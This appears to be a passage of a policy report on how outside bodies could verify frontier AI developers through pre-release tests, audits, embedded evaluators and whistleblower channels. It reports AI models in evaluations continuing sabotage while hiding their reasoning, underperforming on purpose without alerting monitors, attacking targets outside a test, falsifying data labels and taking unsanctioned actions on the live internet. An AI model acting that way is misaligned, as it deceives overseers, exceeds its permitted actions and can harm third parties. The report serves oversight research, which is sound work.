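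A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which captured the network in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also captured a second network that the earlier version had failed to capture (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A deciding body with only the April report would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name.

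UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. Anthropic supplied pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which AISI tested alongside two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. None of the four started any sabotage. AISI then gave them work histories in which an earlier agent had already begun to sabotage the task. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

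When the history contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning did not match the work it presented in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for the two older models. AISI could not have measured this through queries alone. The cause is uncertain, and in real use a model might rarely be given a half-finished act of sabotage to continue.

To test GPT-6 Astra, AISI built simulations of hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise (also simulated), for example by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people use. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

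There is no agreed rule for which of these results should stop a model's development or release. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers pause whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models. They called the definition of "fail" one of the most important and difficult parts of the scheme, and left it open. The definition matters in cases like Astra, which OpenAI released with stronger safeguards after its tests put the model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. A test of ability cannot show whether those safeguards were sufficient.

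### How much a clean result rules out

If testers run a model 3,000 times and see no failures, its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3,000. Statisticians usually set an upper bound on p at the value that makes this chance 5%. That value is very close to 3 divided by the number of runs, which here is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. It is called the 95% upper bound because any higher failure rate would make a clean result less than 5% likely.

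A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but popular models run very often. At one million runs a day, it allows up to 1,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need three million clean runs. That may be feasible for short tasks, but not for the simulated network attack, where each attempt can use 100 million tokens. Ten attempts without a success would still leave room for a success rate of about 26%. (The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few runs.)

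The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. If they don't, the bound can be far too low, as Apollo Research's test of Astra shows. In the test, which OpenAI summarises in the system card, Astra had to label data for a simulated study of AI model welfare. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, it falsified nothing, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, it falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%. A tester who had tried only the first prompt would have reported a bound eleven times lower than the rate under the second. The results of AISI's two versions of the Astra exercise differed by a factor of 30 for a similar reason.

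One remedy is to test on real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's past use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the final step of each with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misconduct, meaning something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 73 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. If the flags are right, Astra would take about 630 such actions in every million similar tasks.

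Tests based on how a company's staff actually use a model provide better evidence than invented scenarios, because the mix of tasks is real. But an outside body could repeat them only with access to the company's logs, and staff at an AI company use models differently from the public. The number of failures is also a poor guide to the harm each one does, since one successful theft of model weights might matter more than a thousand careless deletions.

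### Models that recognise a test

A failure rate measured in testing is no guide to a model's behavior in use if the model behaves well only when it detects signs of testing. Models' reasoning now often mentions the possibility of a test. In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. These figures count only written mentions, so the true rate of test awareness could be higher.

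Testers have tried to make their scenarios more realistic. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used a second model to simulate users and software. They showed models a pair of transcripts, one from this simulation and one from real use at AISI, and asked which was the test. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios remained easier to spot because the situations are unusual. In AISI's later round, every model could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

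Souly and colleagues partly defend such tests. A task that looks suspicious because of its subject should look just as suspicious in real use, so the model's behaviour in the test may still be representative. This argument works for tasks that companies actually give their models, but it is less convincing for rare, high-stakes situations, which a model might meet for the first time in a test. Souly and colleagues also concede that a model inclined to sabotage might wait until it was very confident that nobody would catch it.

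Bad behaviour in a test is usually more informative than good behaviour, but it also has to be interpreted carefully. Astra often considered that AISI's exercise might be simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly identified them as fake, the 12% figure is weaker evidence of real-world danger. AISI is running further experiments to test this.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real system for a simulated one, so a model's actions are not necessarily harmless just because it believes it is in a test. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI gave agents live internet access in 122 runs of two of its cybersecurity exercises. It found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations, according to its technical paper as quoted by the blogger Willison. The agents'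 attempts failed and caused no known harm. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as part of an attempted supply-chain attack. Researchers did not know when the agent realised that its actions were real, or how far it thought the situation was fictional (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)).

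eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* points out that AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the results do not apply directly to ordinary customers' use. They are more relevant to a company's own research, where models may run with fewer restrictions.

Testers with access to a model's internals might eventually be able to detect deliberate underperformance from its activations, which would solve part of the problem. For now they mostly rely on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra could underperform when instructed to without alerting monitors built to catch it.

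### Models that developers never submit

Testing tied to a release date leaves out models that a company uses only internally, such as OpenAI's research prototype in the Hugging Face breach.

The obvious remedy is to test models before internal use. OpenAI has done a version of this since the breach, requiring Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation and then go through a period of restricted use. It also paused work that did not comply with the new safeguards until that work complied. But the evaluation is OpenAI's own, and OpenAI decides what counts as a pass.

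CAISI has already examined models that were not public, so secrecy need not prevent outside testing. A future agreement could require testing when a developer first uses a model internally, rather than when it releases the model. Developers could object that a model in training changes constantly, and that stopping to test every version would slow their research. They could instead supply versions from agreed points in training, which Charnock and colleagues include even in their most basic level of access. Testers cannot request a model they don't know about, so they would still depend on developers to disclose which models exist.

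### Short windows and withdrawn access

Independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before its launch and now may have as little as five days, according to an interviewee in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Apollo Research had three days with Astra, two of them with fast access to a version that showed its reasoning. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, given the short testing period and the model's awareness of being tested.

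Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. Deeper access can partly compensate for a short testing period. For example, if testers can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, they need fewer runs to get a precise estimate. But if the testing period is longer, the developer may change the model before release, leaving testers with results for an outdated version.

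Giving testers permanent access is better than lengthening the wait before each launch. OpenAI and UK AISI have worked this way on safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025, without tying the work to a particular release. Permanent access also lets testers repeat old tests as models improve. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. Computing power, as well as time, limits what tests reveal. AISI has warned that developers and policymakers may underestimate a model if they test it on a small computing budget, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

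Pre-release testing depends on the developer's continued consent, which its home government can influence. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld another model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI that month.

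Britain could respond by making testing a legal condition of selling a model there, but it had not announced such a requirement when eWeek reported on the question. Such a law would give AISI a firmer claim to models on the British market. Like the EU's law, it might not cover models that a company used only internally, and developers might face contradictory orders from two governments. An international body that relied on voluntary testing would be in a weaker position than AISI, which lost access to three models in one week despite years of working with these companies.

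## What do evaluators working inside a company add?

Unlike a pre-release test, which examines a model, an audit examines the company that built it, including its records, its staff, the models it runs internally, and whether it applies the safeguards it describes in public. Many of the facts relevant to a pause are about the company. Even a perfect test of every model on sale would have missed the internal OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Lehane wrote that OpenAI monitors everything Astra does inside the company, but querying Astra cannot confirm this. An auditor could compare the list of running agents with the monitoring system's records, see what happened to its alerts, and question the people who received them.

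An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has access close to that of an employee and stays at the company, unlike auditors who visit for only a few weeks. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. Conversations can reveal information that files do not, as the German wiki case suggests.

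### Auditing a whole company

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a review by independent experts with deep, secure access to non-public information. The experts check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. A company could pass the check on its claims and still do badly on its practices, for instance if it accurately described weak security.

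The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A body considering a pause would care mostly about the first three. Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. They say that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and company governance, and that even a model used only inside the company can cause harm. An auditor who found a model's safeguards sound could still be wrong about the company if its researchers were running a copy without those safeguards.

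Besides the model, they ask for access to training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff for interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope. A few members of the team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

Outsiders can conclude more from an audit when the auditors had to take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade this reliance on trust with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

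| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What an outsider could conclude | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, much of it taken on the company's word | Claims about a particular system hold up, if the company's information is right | The best of current practice; recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, a view of the whole company | The company manages its risks well or badly, barring serious deception | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
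| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | The same, with more confidence, though some deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions of all | The company has not deceived the auditors about anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

A body deciding on a pause would find AAL-4 audits most useful, because a developer facing a pause has a strong motive to deceive. Until auditors can work at that level, the reliability of a favourable report depends on the company's honesty. An unfavourable report is more reliable, since a company has little reason to invent evidence against itself. Even an AAL-1 audit could therefore support a pause, though it could do little to rule one out.

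Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues expect some findings to become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes its models and the software around them. They propose that auditors periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and expire when they changed. A deciding body could then tell whether an older report still applied.

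The public would get a summary or a redacted version of the report. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version, and a deciding body would need to get it too.

Brundage and colleagues have several proposals to keep auditors independent:

- auditors disclose their financial relationships;
- standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor;
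- people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, wait out a cooling-off period;
- an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Some of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could be hired as auditors, so they are not neutral about how much auditing is needed. The proposal for an outside body to discipline auditors suggests that they took the problem seriously.

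### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan to slow AI development that starts with embedded evaluators. He considered this urgent because AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei argued that every frontier developer should admit a team of outside evaluators to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and called on governments to require it of other developers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial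 control.

Sam Altman also said he would welcome outside evaluators inside OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Within days of Amodei's essay, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". METR has also had deep access at OpenAI, for a review it published in October.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. A Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of the terms. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working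 on alignment risks. The company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, this is probably close to AAL-2. The team can look across the whole company and does not have to rely on written answers. But it uses the company's laptops and tools, so it would struggle to rule out that somebody had hidden a system or a set of records from it.

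Besides METR, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It also mentions early discussions with Hugging Face. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead Accenture's work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

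By November, Amodei wanted US legislation, and embedded evaluators were among the measures he thought it could include. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed them as one of five possible elements, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to pace the frontier. The essay reported that Anthropic had begun work with embedded evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had called for similar steps across the industry. Companies that signed the accord, including Anthropic, pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but Anthropic's arrangement with embedded evaluators remained voluntary.

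Amodei intends the evaluators to support pacing, which means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm they have done so. Pacing does not mean a pause. The November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, although it adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The evaluators need much the same evidence as a deciding body would, because both need to know whether safety work is keeping up with capabilities.

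### What METR could publish

On 5 November METR published two documents based on extensive non-public data from Anthropic. One assessed how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, a question that public figures have not settled. The evaluators wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...".

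METR used its right to disclose that this had happened, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing and why, which is more than they can learn from a company's own report.

Readers of the published version still cannot check the reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. If all the evidence had pointed the same way, readers would lose little by trusting METR's conclusion. Because the evidence was ambiguous, a second team might have reached a different conclusion, and a body making a decision from the published version alone could not tell whether that was likely.

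This problem is especially bad for evidence about AI research. The best way to show that AI has sped up a developer's research is to describe what the research achieved, which is what competitors would like to know. A safeguard test or an incident log is easier to publish because it reveals less about how to build a better model.

The redaction terms for this assessment also seem broader than the ones Anthropic announced in October, which covered narrow categories. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from its assessment. The two sets of terms may fall under separate agreements. Either way, a deciding body would have to read the terms behind each report rather than rely on a company's general promise of editorial freedom.

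The other document gives a better idea of what inside access can achieve. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. It also gave METR a private version and other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have found it much harder to challenge the company on this point. The disagreement also shows that an invited evaluator can contradict its host in public, although in this case METR considered the danger low.

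The review was published 113 days after the date it concerned, so a body that relied on publication would have learned only then that a developer might have passed one of its own warning signs. Embedded evaluators can see evidence earlier than anyone else outside the company, but that does little to help a decision-making body that has to wait for the public report.

### How independent is an invited evaluator?

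In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published on the legal website Just Security in October, Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it does not, because METR lacks independence and staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

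Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison is reasonable, but accountancy is a large profession and few people can judge a frontier model, so strict independence rules might exclude many of those able to do the work. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods and disclosure, which would reduce conflicts of interest without removing them.

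Anthropic has announced a team of six, which makes the objection about the number of evaluators easier to assess. Six people can interview staff, sample records and challenge a risk report, but they cannot read millions of agent runs, so they would depend on Anthropic's own tools to search incident logs. More evaluators would help, particularly if they worked on different risks.

Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors work for the state, and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic has given up its veto over publication, but that does not oblige it to keep the evaluators or to show them everything. A company that expelled its evaluators would attract suspicion, which gives them some protection, though less when the company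 is hiding something that would look worse than the expulsion.

The home government could also interfere, as the White House reportedly did with UK AISI's testing. It might ask companies to restrict embedded evaluators too, especially if some worked for a foreign or international body.

A developer can influence an evaluation less openly by choosing and paying the evaluator. Experts worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Even if every evaluator is honest, a company can pick one whose methods tend to produce mild conclusions, or decline to renew a contract after a harsh report. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a large firm and may not need Anthropic's fees, but it earns money by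 helping businesses and governments use AI, so a finding that frontier models are too dangerous could hurt its other work.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have proposed stricter terms. Under AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an evaluator would have no other significant business with the developer and would accept no payment that depended on its findings. The evaluator would keep its funding even if it embarrassed the company, and would be protected from retaliatory lawsuits. Each developer would admit several organisations, which could say publicly where they disagreed with one another or with the company's staff. Redactions would have a time limit and could protect only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.

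The exception for intellectual property is wide. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk. The November redactions fit that description. The signatories' terms would have shortened the argument over those redactions, but might not have changed the result.

Developers may also limit what evaluators see during their work. Reuters reported that the companies feared evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and that the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the embedded teams. An employee is unlikely to admit to an outsider that a safeguard has failed while a colleague listens, which is why the signatories of the September letter want candid one-to-one conversations. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, in a dispute over sensitive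 information, may have made its staff more cautious.

Another measure would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make companies harder to compare. If different teams used different methods to examine Anthropic and OpenAI, the body making the decision might not know whether one company was more dangerous or just had stricter evaluators. Shared methods would help, but hardly any exist.

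The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra is mainly concerned about the lack of methods, which greater independence would not fix. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on it. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself made public so that others can dispute it. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

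Cotra's objection is persuasive for predictions about a model's future behaviour, but less so for questions of fact about the company. Even without a mature science of AI risk, an embedded evaluator can establish whether a monitor was switched on, how many incidents the company logged in a month, how much computing power went to AI-designed experiments, and who overruled an objection to a launch. A deciding body would get more reliable answers if it asked evaluators for such facts first and treated their overall judgement of risk as expert opinion.

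### Reporting to an international body

Unlike a bank supervisor, who reports to a regulator, an embedded evaluator at an AI company has a right to publish rather than a duty to inform anyone. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. An evaluator who discovered something alarming could have to choose between publishing slowly, with redactions, and talking privately with the company.

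The simplest change would be to write a duty to report into the evaluators' terms. The September letter calls for prompt and unfiltered communication with company boards, and a similar clause could cover communication with a deciding body. It would need to specify what evaluators must report and how quickly. They might have to report a serious incident, a model that has plausibly crossed a warning threshold, or a refusal of access. Under such a rule, METR could have reported its doubts about Anthropic's threshold as soon as it had them.

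Redactions would need separate treatment. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting information was that it could help other developers, and an international body that builds no AI has no direct use for it. Evaluators could in principle give the body the full evidence and the public a shorter version, but the body's members would include governments with AI companies of their own. Anthropic would fear that an official from China might pass its methods to a Chinese developer, and a Chinese developer would fear the same of American officials. Without credible protection against this, companies would probably insist that the body receive no more than the public does.

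The body would also have to choose the evaluators, or at least approve them, and pay them from a common fund. Developers could contribute to the fund without deciding who received the money. The body would not need many evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a proposed US framework, counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that at this scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Teams of six at five labs would be 30 people. Even if the work needed three times as many, the body could hire them if it could match what developers pay. The same comment warns that an evaluation requirement is binding only to the extent that the evaluator has the staff to carry it out.

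Evaluators would also need protection from removal. A developer could ask the body to replace someone who leaked secrets, but could not remove a team on its own. This would require a law in the developer's home country, because a contract that the company can end would not protect them. Amodei's proposed legislation could provide this protection at American companies. Chinese developers would need to accept equivalent terms, because a body with evaluators in only one country could not verify a pause covering both.

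The European Commission can already request information from developers, and a request could probably cover the unredacted version of an evaluator's report if the developer holds a copy. The Commission would not need the evaluator's cooperation or a change to the evaluator's contract, but the AI Act's limits on sharing would still apply.

Evaluators could offer a more limited signal without a treaty. They could publicly state at fixed intervals whether they still have the access they need, whether the company has refused any request, and whether redactions affect their main conclusions. METR already makes the last of these statements. Such statements would reveal no trade secrets, and a deciding body would learn quickly if a company began to restrict access.

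## Can employees safely report to an outside body?

Embedded evaluators learn much of what they know by talking to staff, and the company can end the arrangement. An employee who sees something wrong could instead go directly to a regulator or a deciding body. To do that safely, she needs a protected channel, which keeps her identity confidential and forbids retaliation. The EU has built one for breaches of its AI Act, and California protects some staff who report to American authorities. Neither the EU's rules nor the American laws written for AI staff name an international body as a recipient of reports.

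### What a protected channel needs

A report achieves little unless its recipient can act on it. The EU's AI Office can formally demand documents after receiving a tip, whereas a journalist can only publish the information.

The channel also has to protect the reporter's identity. The recipient of a confidential report knows the employee's name and keeps it secret, while the recipient of an anonymous report never learns it. Anonymity is safer for the employee, but it makes the report harder to assess unless the recipient can ask questions. Neither protects her much if only a few people knew the information she reported, because the company can guess which of them disclosed it.

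The law must also forbid retaliation, which is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite the case to show that outsiders can establish little about a dismissal and that colleagues may see it as a clear warning.

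Finally, the channel must release staff from secrecy agreements. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of them withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, while many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was still legal.

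Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's approval before telling federal authorities anything, and to give up any reward for doing so. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

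A secrecy agreement can deter employees from reporting even when no court would enforce it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by Congress's audit office that sweeping agreements have this effect because employees do not know the agreements are unenforceable. The SEC therefore treats imposing such an agreement as a violation whether or not it silences anybody, and one company paid an $18 million penalty. A law that only cancels the agreement after someone has spoken does less to help employees who are still deciding whether to report.

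### The EU's whistleblower tool

The AI Office launched its whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models may use it, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. The tool also covers providers of other AI systems that the Office supervises. Users can report in any official EU language and attach documents.

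The reporter does not have to give a name, and can stay anonymous while reading messages from the AI Office and answering its questions through a secure inbox that the tool opens. The Office should confirm receipt within seven working days, say within fourteen whether the matter falls within its powers, and within three months, or six in exceptional cases, describe what it has done. Those deadlines suit ordinary enforcement, but a body deciding on a pause might need an answer within days.

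An anonymous inbox is important because it lets a regulator ask the employee follow-up questions. A single anonymous message that a company is hiding a dangerous model gives the regulator almost nothing to check. After two or three exchanges, the regulator may know which log to request and for what dates, and can then use its formal powers to request it without mentioning the tip.

The tool covers breaches of the AI Act, so the Office may be unable to take a case from an employee worried about a danger that doesn't violate the Act. It is also unclear how far the Act covers models in testing and internal use, which causes the same difficulty for employees' reports as for the Commission's own requests.

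Until August 2026, confidentiality was the main protection for people who used the EU's AI Act whistleblower tool. Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning that legal protection would apply only to reports made from 2 August 2026, although some reports about product safety, privacy or information security already qualified. Since that date, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act. It forbids retaliation and protects reporters from liability for breaking a secrecy agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

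Only one of the two kinds of protection, anonymity, extends fully to an engineer in California. The European Commission describes the tool as open to people professionally connected to a provider and sets no condition about where they work. She can use it from San Francisco as easily as from Paris, with the same anonymity.

The EU directive's legal protection probably does not extend to employees in the United States. A directive takes effect through the national laws of the member states, which their courts and labour authorities enforce. If OpenAI dismissed someone at a European office for using the tool, a court there could order a remedy. If it dismissed an engineer employed in San Francisco, she would bring her claim in an American court under American law. She might be able to argue for European jurisdiction, but only after losing her job. Most of the staff who train OpenAI's and Anthropic's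 models work in the United States, so even the strongest legal protection in Europe would probably not cover most of the people with the best evidence.

### California and the other American laws

California's Senate Bill 53 is the main American law in force that specifically protects AI staff. Its whistleblower section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for a protected report, or from making any contract or policy that prevents such a report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the state's rules for frontier AI.

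| Law | Whom it protects | Recipients outside the company | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through work | The AI Office and national authorities | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | California's Attorney General; federal authorities | In force |
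| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody, since an amendment in March 2026 | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | The US Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | A bill |

SB 53 gives employees strong procedural protections. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff into silence. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send the reporter monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses.

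The law is much weaker on which employees it protects. It covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risks of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An engineer who maintains the training cluster could know about a secret training run and not be covered. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Other staff can use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of legal violations, not warnings about dangerous but lawful activity.

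The danger must also be very large. Sayidali and colleagues put SB 53's threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A deciding body might need to know about a training run that a company has concealed, even if no one can say that it will cause harm on that scale.

The original version of New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, had a section protecting employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, but the final version dropped it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Polk lists the absence of whistleblower protections among the main differences from California's law. Illinois signed a law modelled on the New York and California laws in July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the Illinois law's central provisions as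 reporting duties for companies.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. These protections would cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no 50-casualty threshold. They would also let staff disclose trade secrets to the relevant oversight bodies, but not to the public, according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*. Efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress by 1 October, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

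*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) identifies several gaps in the bill. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law must also show that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. No other federal whistleblower law has that test, and a company could defend itself by citing almost any response, however superficial. The bill does not expressly stop an employer from retaliating through an employee's visa, a serious omission in an industry that recruits worldwide. It also leaves unclear whether clawing back shares counts as retaliation.

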